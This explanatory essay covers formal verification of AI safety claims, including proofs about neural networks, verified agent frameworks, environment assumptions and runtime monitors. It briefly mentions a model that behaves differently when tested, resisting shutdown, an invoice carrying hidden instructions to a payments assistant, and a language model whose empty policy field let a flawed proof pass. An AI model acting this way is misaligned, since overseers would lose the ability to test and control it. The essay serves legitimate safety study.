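# Which AI safety properties can be verified in principle

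## What verifying a property of an AI system means

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish how a program or a circuit behaves. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Many researchers would like the same assurance about AI systems, whose behaviour comes out of training and not out of instructions that somebody wrote line by line. They start from a *guarantee*, a safety claim in ordinary words. Four guarantees will serve as examples:

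- Claim A: a payments assistant never sends money to an unapproved account.
- Claim B: a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.
- Claim C: an assistant does not deceive its user.
- Claim D: a system lets people shut it down.

Each of these properties can be stated in one short sentence, but mathematics can capture far more of some than of others. The terms for judging them are easiest to learn on something much simpler than an AI system.

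### A small program and its specification

Consider a program that pays office expenses out of a budget of 100 euros.

```
paid = 0
repeat forever:
    read the next request, a whole number of euros from 1 to 255
    if paid + request <= 100:
        pay the request
        paid = paid + request
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

The *system* is whatever the claim is about, in this case the program and the computer that runs it. A *model of the system* is a mathematical description of it, which here consists of one whole number called `paid` and a rule for how each request changes that number. (An "AI model", by contrast, is a trained neural network.) A *trace* is a record of the sequence of states, inputs and actions in one run. In one trace, requests for 60, 50 and 40 euros arrive, and the program pays the 60, refuses the 50 and pays the 40. A *specification* is a mathematical statement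 precise enough that a given system either meets it or does not. For this program, it could require that payments total at most 100 euros at every point in every trace.

Requests can keep arriving for ever, so there are infinitely many traces and nobody can check them one by one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the usual way to cover them all, which is to find an *invariant*, a property of the program's states that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. A suitable invariant here is that `paid` equals the sum of the payments so far and is at most 100. Both figures start at 0. A refusal changes neither. A payment adds the same amount to both, and it happens only if the new total is at most 100. The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps, so the program meets its specification.

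That proof is about whole numbers that can grow without limit. Suppose the computer stores the sum in a single byte, which holds the numbers 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. With 100 euros already paid, a request for 156 brings the sum to 256, which the byte stores as 0. The comparison then succeeds, and the program pays out 156 euros that it does not have. The proof is still correct about the model, but the model does not include the byte's limited range.

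### What tests, samples, exhaustive checks and proofs establish

A tester might never notice the fault, because if all the test requests lie between 1 and 155, the sum cannot exceed 255 and even a million tests will pass. A failed test shows that the program violates its specification, but a passed test shows only that the program meets it for the input tested. Kang and Kim cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

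Random sampling supports a stronger conclusion, but only with an added assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures occur independently with probability *p* per mile, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the car needs about three million miles without a failure. Both figures assume that later driving resembles the test driving. The paper notes that this assumption would fail if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars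 once they were used to them. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the system can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

A computer can check the expenses program exhaustively in a moment. Until something goes wrong, `paid` can take 101 values and a request can take 255, which makes 25,755 combinations. In the one-byte version, the check would find 5,050 that lead to overpayment. Had it found none, the result would have been a proof, because the check covers every combination. Exhaustive checks are difficult for larger systems. As Kang and Kim point out, a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and real machines have billions of bits. A proof by invariant avoids enumerating the states, since it applies to an arbitrary state and an arbitrary step.

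Dalrymple and colleagues rank these methods on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, and automated searches for failing inputs are in the middle. Level 8 requires a search that can, after a finite running time, quantify how much of the system's state space it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero where there is a proof, and level 10 adds that people can read and check the argument. They think strong guarantees begin at level 8. A method can also combine sampling and proof by proving a bound on a probability. The meaning of any such result depends on whether it covers every case, most cases under a stated assumption, or only the cases that someone tried.

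### Verifiers and certificates

A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a model of a system and a specification and tries to determine whether the model meets the specification. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness and completeness for neural network verifiers. A verifier is *sound* if every proof it produces is valid and every counterexample is genuine. It is *complete* if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. For example, an analysis of the expenses program that ignores the `if` and treats every request as a payment could not prove that the limit holds, although it does hold in the whole-number model. The analysis is sound as long as it outputs "unknown" in such cases, but it is incomplete.

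A *certificate* for a claim is finite evidence that a terminating procedure can check. The invariant above, with the three short arguments for it, is a certificate. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives the general form: a proof checker takes a statement and a candidate proof, and returns 1 if the proof is valid in a fixed theory and 0 if it is not. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great ingenuity or a powerful AI system that nobody trusts. Users need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at a few hundred lines of code.

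Even that trust can be misplaced. Lean is a widely used language for writing proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes to a July 2026 release, reports that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. A separate checker did not have this fault, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and an unrelated bug in the second checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes for September, reports three more soundness faults, which testers found with the help of AI. The developers fixed all of these faults, but every proof that a verifier accepts still depends on the assumption that the verifier is sound.

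### Undecidable and intractable questions

A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if some procedure answers it correctly for every program in finitely many steps, and *undecidable* if no procedure can. The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) includes among these undecidable questions whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions. A question is *intractable* if a procedure exists but needs more time or memory than anyone could supply. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network with an *L*-bit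 input. Testing all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs would show what the network does, but at *L* = 300 there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

For neural networks there are better methods than trying every input, but no known method is fast on every network. The theoretical results mostly concern networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying that such a network's output never exceeds a given limit is coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer and a single output. A method that was fast on all these networks would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has a related hardness result for networks only four units wide. Tool builders therefore have to choose between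 a complete verifier, which can take exponential time in the worst case, and an incomplete one, which is faster but leaves some questions open (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

Undecidability does not rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe, though people often cite it as if it did. As Kang and Kim explain, the theorems show only that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Three short arguments were enough to settle the case of the expenses program, although some safe programs will have no proof in a given theory. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with known guarantees, instead of training an arbitrary system and then asking whether it is safe. They suggest placing a filter behind the network that replaces any output rejected by a "judge" function with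 a harmless one. The combined system then meets the judge's standard by construction, provided that the network always finishes. A single pass through a network does finish, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever unless something, such as a cap on the number of steps, stops it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, warns of this problem.

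In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems: no algorithm can use a general AI system's current safety certificate to determine whether the system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment. The argument about self-modification applies Rice's theorem a second time, to the property of staying safe through a change, so it again concerns a procedure for all systems. It does not rule out a proof about one system whose designers have restricted how it may change. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a system has given up some of its generality. That may well be true, and the loss is worth weighing, but it does not make verification impossible.

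### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, is the best-known plan for applying verification to advanced AI. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. "Safety" has a broad meaning here. In formal methods, a *safety property* is narrower, a property whose violations can always be seen in some finite part of a trace, unlike a *liveness property* such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

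The expenses program needs no world model because its specification covers only requests and payments. A specification that rules out harm usually does need one, because harm usually depends on outcomes. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen, so the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. A certificate for such a system is only as reliable as the biology in its world model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models for open-ended settings.

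### Three questions about any guarantee

The phrase "verifiable in principle" runs together three questions, and a guarantee can pass one of them and fail another.

1. Can anyone state the guarantee formally?
2. Could any procedure check the statement?
3. Would a positive answer establish what people wanted?

The filter that Melo and colleagues propose makes checking almost trivial because it inspects each output as it comes. They concede that the main difficulty is then defining the judge, which means stating the guarantee. In the one-byte computer example, the specification was clear and the proof was correct, but the budget was still overspent. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a proof of safety carries over to the deployed system, none of which the proof itself establishes. The verifier must be sound, its theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people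 mean by safety, and the model must match the system in use.

Claim A looks the most tractable of the example claims, because account numbers and a list of approved accounts are already formal objects. A proof would still offer little protection if a fraudster had got an account onto the list. Stating claim B requires comparing a system's runs with one another, which makes it a *hyperproperty*, a property of the whole set of traces. Claim C runs into a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues raise about harmful advice. One could require that an AI system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of the system. Claim D concerns what a system would do on receiving a command that may never come, so a record of ordinary use may not include that command.

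## Decide whether the claim is about the model or about its effects

The claim "the payments assistant never sends money to an unapproved account" does not specify what someone would have to examine to show that it is true. There are four candidates, and a proof about one may not settle the question for the others.

- The trained network, as a mathematical function. Its weights turn an input text into an output text, and the claim is that no input produces an order to pay an unapproved account.
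- The software through which the network acts. A network produces only text or numbers, and ordinary code has to read them and contact the bank. The claim is that this code never passes on such an order.
- The *closed loop* of system and surroundings, in which the system's outputs change the world and the changed world supplies its next inputs. Here the loop includes the bank and the staff who keep the list of approved accounts.
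- Outcomes for people. The claim is then that the company does not lose money to someone who has no right to it.

It helps to ask what evidence would show a violation. For the network, a single input and its output are enough. For the software, the evidence would be a log of orders to the bank. For the loop, it would be a record of what both sides did over time. For the outcome, someone has to find out who now has the money.

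### The machine and the world

Software engineers faced this problem earlier. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates the *machine*, the hardware and software that engineers build, from its *environment*, the part of the world in which people want something to be true. A *requirement* is a relationship that people want among things in the environment. *Domain knowledge* is facts about the environment that hold however the machine behaves.

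Jackson and Zave use "specification" in a narrower sense than the previous section did. Theirs describes only the behaviour of the machine, so "machine specification" is a clearer name for it here. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It mentions only things that the machine and the environment share, such as a message that passes between them. "The owner of the account is honest" fails this condition.
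2. It constrains only what the machine controls. "Nobody submits a forged invoice" fails.
3. Its constraints do not refer to the future. "Pay only suppliers who will deliver" fails.

Jackson (1997) gives a practical reason for such limits in *The meaning of requirements*: a programmer should be able to build the machine from the specification without knowing anything more about the environment.

Domain knowledge *K* and machine specification *S* must together entail the requirement *R*, which logicians write as *K*, *S* ⊢ *R*. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this rule to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. For claim A, the three parts could be:

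- *R*: the company's money goes only to accounts that the finance department has approved.
- *S*: the machine orders a payment only if the account number is on a stored list.
- *K*: the finance department has approved every account on the list, and the bank moves the company's money only on the machine's orders and only to the account named in each order.

The requirement follows because if money moves, the machine ordered the transfer, so the account is on the list and the finance department has therefore approved it. Suppose a clerk mistypes a number when adding a supplier. The machine still meets *S*, and a proof of *S* is still correct, but money can go to a stranger. Inspecting the code would not reveal the error, because the error is in *K*. The statements in *K* are the proof's *environment assumptions*, and the next section explains how to choose them when nobody knows the environment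 well.

### What a proof about a computer proves

Brian Cantwell Smith doubted that engineers could ever write down all the domain knowledge they rely on. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) starts with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that there is no reason to think a proof of the program's correctness would have revealed the problem. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their specification would have left it out too.

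Smith distinguishes a program, a simplified model of the world, and the world itself. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, and both rely on the same model. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof does not show how well the model fits the world, and he thought there was no theory of that fit. Simulations do not show this either, because they run inside the model.

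Even the comparison between program and specification can go wrong. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number *C*, with the specification *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer then forbids the answer 1, the program could return −1 and −14.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argues in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but can only gather evidence about a program on a computer because it is part of a physical process. He concludes that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

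Ten verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They said that Fetzer had attacked a parody and that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had done so when he wrote that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. A reader later pointed out that quotations of this passage in the debate had omitted Hoare's qualification that the program is run "in any given environment".

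Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviews the dispute and reports another reply, from Bevier and two colleagues. They argue that a physical logic gate follows its mathematical description so closely that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who thinks the difference is fatal would have to give up physics as well. Barwise himself regards program verification as applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a mathematical model and apply to a real computer to the extent that the model fits it. He calls the mistake of treating the two as the same thing the "Fallacy of Identification". He also separates *program correctness*, where the machine carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, where it does the intended job in the world. He judges that models of computers are very good but models of users are poor, because they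 would have to include what the users believe and want.

Barwise's position is the most useful for judging guarantees. Fetzer's objection applies equally to every proof about a physical object, so it gives no reason to trust one guarantee more than another. The fit between model and world does vary between guarantees, and it tends to get worse as claims move from the network towards the people it affects. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later made Smith's point in a column that egdaylight quotes. She writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

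### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

The difference between a network and its effects is unusually well documented for ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace the table.

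Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, called the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or strong right turn at 3 degrees per second.

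In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks with a solver that searches for counterexamples. It expresses the network as linear equations plus one constraint for each ReLU unit, adds the conditions for a violation, and looks for an input that satisfies everything. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Each network has 300 ReLU units that can be on or off, so a naive search could face 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. The solver instead tries to repair broken constraints one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

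| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
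| Six properties of single networks, e.g. "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out |

In total, 130 of the 171 checks ended in a proof. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, so the property was a poor statement of what people wanted. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues also warn that their solver uses rounded arithmetic. It monitors the rounding error, but the results are not strictly sound in the sense of the previous section.

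These were impressive results for 2017, since earlier testing had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to another type of network, still cites them as a sign that the method could work on networks in real use. But every property in the table is *open-loop*, meaning that it relates one input to one output. The properties don't describe how an aircraft moves after it receives the advice, or what the networks recommend a second later, so none of them states that the aircraft do not collide.

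### The same networks in a closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the aircraft do not collide under generous assumptions. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory immediately and turns at exactly the stated rate. They define a collision as the aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and they check for one every second.

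The method works backwards from collisions. Bak and Tran first round the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, so that the number of possible inputs is finite and a computer can run the networks on all of them. They divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups, using 4 ranges of position, 11 of the drone's speed, 12 of the intruder's speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion. For each group, the program computes where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, keeps only the situations in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, and repeats the step. If it runs out of earlier situations, that group is unreachable. If it gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from a safe start to a collision.

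It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get clear. In another, the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back into that path. A network can therefore order the turn that the open-loop properties require without preventing a collision.

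In terms of Jackson and Zave's rule, the properties that Katz and colleagues proved are part of *S*, the laws of motion are part of *K*, and *R* is the absence of collisions. At Thule, the domain knowledge was wrong. Here, it assumed easier conditions than real ones, but *R* still failed because the proven properties were too weak to entail it and the networks' actual behaviour did not prevent all collisions.

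Random simulation missed the fastest collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million. The drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, while the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million simulated encounters produced about 7 collisions, none with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found one at 964.

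Bak and Tran did obtain one broad proof of safety, which shows that under their assumptions no collision is possible if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. To rely on it, an operator would have to build the rounding into the aircraft, which Bak and Tran suggest could make certification easier. They studied an early prototype, so their work does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

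### Proofs about the software around an AI model

Nobody can currently analyse a large language model as thoroughly as Katz and colleagues analysed networks of 300 units. This matters less for claims that can be made about the software through which the model acts. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to the *agentic framework*, the ordinary program that receives a model's chosen actions and carries them out.

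They write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI model as a procedure with no body. The proof can rely only on the procedure returning a value of type `Action`, so it has to hold for every such value and every sequence of them. The proof about the expenses program likewise did not depend on who sent the requests or why.

Moon and Varshney call the claims that suit this method *boundary-enforceable*. Such a claim is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on a single step, where *s* is the software's state before the step, *a* is the action the AI model chose, *e* is the event the software lets through to the outside, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. If the software blocks an action, *e* is an event with no effect. The proof first shows that an abstract version of the software satisfies its condition whatever actions arrive. It then shows that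 the abstract and detailed versions start in matching states, that each detailed step matches an abstract step with the same action, and that a detailed step is safe if its matching abstract step is safe. By induction, every step in every trace of the detailed version is safe.

The proof covers PocketFlow, a small framework whose interface has just four types of action. It establishes that the software permits reading files only inside a chosen folder, permits only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

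The guarantee does not depend on what the AI model has learned or how capable it is, but it assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the proof as an event. The theorem does not establish this assumption, called *effect exclusivity*, so it has to come from knowledge of the installation. Moon and Varshney recommend isolating the whole process separately to protect against faults below the interface. Users also have to trust the stated policy, the verifier and the compiler.

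The policy deserves particular attention because language models wrote much of the formal text in this project. In one experiment, the policy template had no field for one of the software's possible effects. A language model left the nearest field empty, so the condition on that field was true because it applied to nothing. The proof passed Dafny and three additional checks meant to catch bad specifications.

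Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation from the method's scope. These properties depend on what a message means, and the proof treats an action only as a value of a certain type. They also claim that no method applied to the AI model itself can give a guarantee that covers every case. This is reasonable for today's language models but too broad in general, since the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in their stated ranges.

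### Claims A and C

Claim A is boundary-enforceable. If *e* is a payment to account *x*, the condition is that *x* is on the approved list in state *s*. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this before any order reaches the bank, and a proof about those lines covers every order the assistant could produce. Proving the same thing about the assistant's weights would be far harder and would add little, since the code blocks payments to unapproved accounts anyway.

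Claim A still depends on the domain knowledge that all payments go through that code and that the list is right. People also have to maintain the list without relying on the assistant, because domain knowledge in Jackson and Zave's sense has to hold however the machine behaves. If these conditions are met, claim A holds for the software and for the accounts that receive money. It does not cover every financial loss, since the assistant could still pay an approved supplier twice. Preventing that requires another boundary-enforceable condition, such as one payment per invoice number.

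Claim C, that an assistant does not deceive its user, differs because it is also about the user. The software can check who receives a message and how long it is. But whether the message deceives depends at least on what the user comes to believe, and the user's beliefs are neither shared with the machine nor under its control. Claim C therefore fails Jackson and Zave's first two conditions for a machine specification. It is a requirement on the world, and deriving it from the machine's behaviour would take domain knowledge about how people interpret what they read. Smith used a similar example in 1985: telephone companies can model lines and connections very well, but not the content of the conversations.

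Parts of claim C can still be enforced at the boundary. A company could require that every account balance the assistant reports match the ledger, and have the software insert the figure. This property is easy to prove and useful. But a message with correct figures can still mislead, for instance by leaving out a payment the user would have questioned.

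## State what the proof assumes about the environment

Every proof about a system in the world includes a description of its environment, even if only "anything can happen". Nobody can describe a city street or a company's suppliers completely, so engineers must decide how to handle what they leave out. They can allow for everything, state an assumption, cover a range of possibilities, use probabilities, or watch for problems while the system runs.

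We can compare these methods using the example of a car with automatic emergency braking, travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The system takes half a second to react, and on a dry road the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes engage and another 25 while it slows down, so it needs 35 metres to stop. People want a guarantee that it never hits anything in its path.

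### Worst cases, assumptions and sets of models

The most cautious method is to let the environment do anything and prove that the system meets its specification in every environment. The proof about the PocketFlow framework came close to this, since it held for every action that the AI model could choose. No such proof is possible for the car, because a pedestrian might step out one metre ahead. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, who study the verification of AI systems, warn that if a verifier allows other drivers every possible manoeuvre, it may report so many unrealistic accidents that its output is useless. The method therefore suits only claims that the system can make true by itself. Even then, the guarantee can fail in operation through a channel that the model leaves out, such as a payment that bypasses the software.

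*Assume-guarantee reasoning* adds an explicit condition to the result, which takes the form *A* ⇒ *G* (if assumption *A* holds, guarantee *G* holds). For the car, *A* could be that the road is dry and that nothing enters the car's path less than 35 metres ahead. The method also lets engineers verify a large system in parts. Suppose the camera software reports every object while it is still at least 50 metres away, and the braking software stops the car in time if every object is reported at least 35 metres away. The camera's guarantee implies the brakes' assumption, so engineers can conclude that the car stops in time without analysing both programs together.

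The theorem gives no guarantee when *A* is false. Engineers can also make the proof too easy by assuming too much. For example, assuming that nothing ever enters the car's path would make the guarantee true even for a car without brakes. Engineers can tell that *A* has failed when they record an event that contradicts it, such as a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead.

Engineers who do not know an exact value can prove the guarantee for a whole set of models. If the road may be wet, they might assume only that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. The guarantee has to hold for every value in that range, and at the lowest one the car needs 60 metres to stop. Such a set is a *sound overapproximation* if it includes everything the real environment can do, along with some things it cannot. Covering the whole set makes the car more cautious, because it has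 to leave 60 metres even on dry roads. If the set is wide enough, only a parked car can be proved safe. The guarantee no longer applies when something happens that no model in the set allows, such as ice that cuts the braking to 3 metres per second every second.

### Probabilities and the error term

A guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. This needs an extra term for the chance that the model is wrong. Let *H* be the event that harm occurs and *A* the event that the assumptions hold. Harm either occurs while they hold or while they do not, so

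P(*H*) = P(*H* and *A*) + P(*H* and not *A*) ≤ P(*H* and *A*) + P(not *A*).

The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm while the assumptions hold plus the probability that the assumptions fail. Suppose a proof limits the first term to 10<sup>−9</sup> per journey, and the assumptions fail on one journey in a thousand, or 10<sup>−3</sup>. The total is then 0.001000001. Over a million journeys, the expected number of cases of harm is up to 0.001 from the first term and up to 1,000 from the second. Making the proof's limit a thousand times smaller would lower the total by about one part in a million, whereas halving the failure rate of the assumptions would almost halve it.

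The bound is pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as harm. If only one failure in a hundred leads to harm, the second term falls to 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is still ten thousand times the first.

The 10<sup>−3</sup> figure usually comes from observation. By the earlier self-driving car calculation, about 3,000 journeys without a failed assumption would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10<sup>−3</sup>. Showing a harm rate below 10<sup>−9</sup> by driving alone would take about three billion journeys. The proof therefore replaces an impractical amount of testing, but only for the part of the risk it covers.

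Probabilistic models need reliable data, and their errors are slow to detect. One accident does not refute a claim that accidents are rare, so people have to notice that events are more frequent than the model predicts, which can take years for rare ones. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore recommend using probabilities only where the data support them and worst cases elsewhere. Some models combine the two approaches by giving a range for each probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann calls for a modelling language that can also express *Knightian uncertainty*, which nobody can put a probability on.

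### Monitoring the assumption during operation

A system can check the proof's assumptions while it runs and switch to a fallback when one fails. The proof then establishes that *G* holds until the monitor raises an alarm, and that the system then reaches a safe state within a stated time. This works only if sensors can check the assumptions, the alarm comes early enough, and the fallback has its own proof.

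Raising the alarm in time is often the difficult part. If the car's monitor detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it correctly detects that the assumption is false, but too late, because the car needs 35 metres to stop. A useful monitor would look for an earlier sign, such as parked vans that block the view, and slow the car to 10 metres per second, a speed from which it can stop in about 11 metres. Seshia and his co-authors propose using algorithms that analyse the system to find the weakest assumption that would make it safe and that its sensors can check. They report that this has worked in simple cases.

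An established design called *simplex* pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup. In a version that Ammann recommends, engineers have to show only that the backup could still recover after the next step or two, which is much easier than proving that the capable controller is always safe.

Monitoring reduces performance because false alarms interrupt the service. Ideally, a failure triggers an alarm before it causes harm, but there will be no alarm if no sensor measures what the assumption is about. For claim A, software can detect when someone adds an account to the approved list without a second signature, but not when an approved supplier becomes dishonest.

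### Cameras and the TaxiNet studies

The braking example assumed that the camera software recognises objects. Seshia and his co-authors discuss a braking system whose camera produces images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. One problem is the number of possible images, 256<sup>1,800,000</sup>, which has more than four million digits. Another is that a proof that a network recognises pedestrians needs a formal definition of which images contain one, and nobody has such a definition. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example its distance from other objects, and working out from this what the network must do.

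Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did something similar in two 2023 studies of TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that helps steer aircraft along a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the correct heading. These requirements are easy to state and the aircraft's movement is easy to model, but no formula gives the image that the camera will record at a given position, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and the marks on the ground.

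One study replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates measured on images with known positions. Suppose the network reports "centre" for 5 out of 100 images taken to the left of the line. The model then gives this error a 5 percent probability at every step when the aircraft is left of the line, and a program calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

Such a table assumes that later images resemble the test images and that successive errors are independent once the position is known. At a 5 percent error rate, the probability of five errors in a row would then be about 3 in 10 million. But if a shadow on the ground caused the first error, it may well cause the next four, and the real probability could be close to 5 percent. Repeated errors in the same direction are also the most likely to take an aircraft off the taxiway.

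In the other study, Păsăreanu and colleagues left out the network and used assume-guarantee reasoning to calculate which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whichever network produced them. Engineers can use the result as a requirement for the network or as a monitor during operation. The proof doesn't need a definition of what a taxiway looks like, but engineers still have to test whether a particular network meets the requirement on real images.

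### Users and attackers

People are harder to model than roads or aircraft because they act on intentions that no sensor measures and change their behaviour once they know how a system works. Seshia and his co-authors consider hand-written models of human behaviour too crude, and they warn that learned models depend heavily on the quality of their data. They propose combining the two approaches, using data from experiments such as driving simulations, and continuing to update the model while it is in use.

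People's behavior is easier to predict in large numbers. An electricity company, for example, can predict the demand of a million households much better than that of one. Ammann accepts that Guaranteed Safe AI is less suited to problems where the actions of individuals matter and do not average out. She also thinks safety for chatbots is probably impossible to specify formally, because language is so open-ended. A chatbot also changes its users, who are part of its environment, and this makes them even harder to describe in advance.

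When there are attackers, engineers can no longer estimate P(not *A*) from past use, because an assumption that failed on one ordinary journey in a thousand may fail every time once an attacker learns how to break it. They therefore go back to considering the worst case, within stated limits. For example, they might assume that an attacker can send any message over the network but can't open the computer, and prove that no such attacker can succeed. For claim A, this proof covers a fraudster who hides instructions to the assistant in an invoice, because the software still checks the account number, but not one who talks a clerk into approving a new account.

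### The dispute over world models

Guaranteed Safe AI depends heavily on world models, and much of the dispute about the plan concerns them. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, Dalrymple (2023) predicted that people would eventually build mathematical models that humans can inspect, covering the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.

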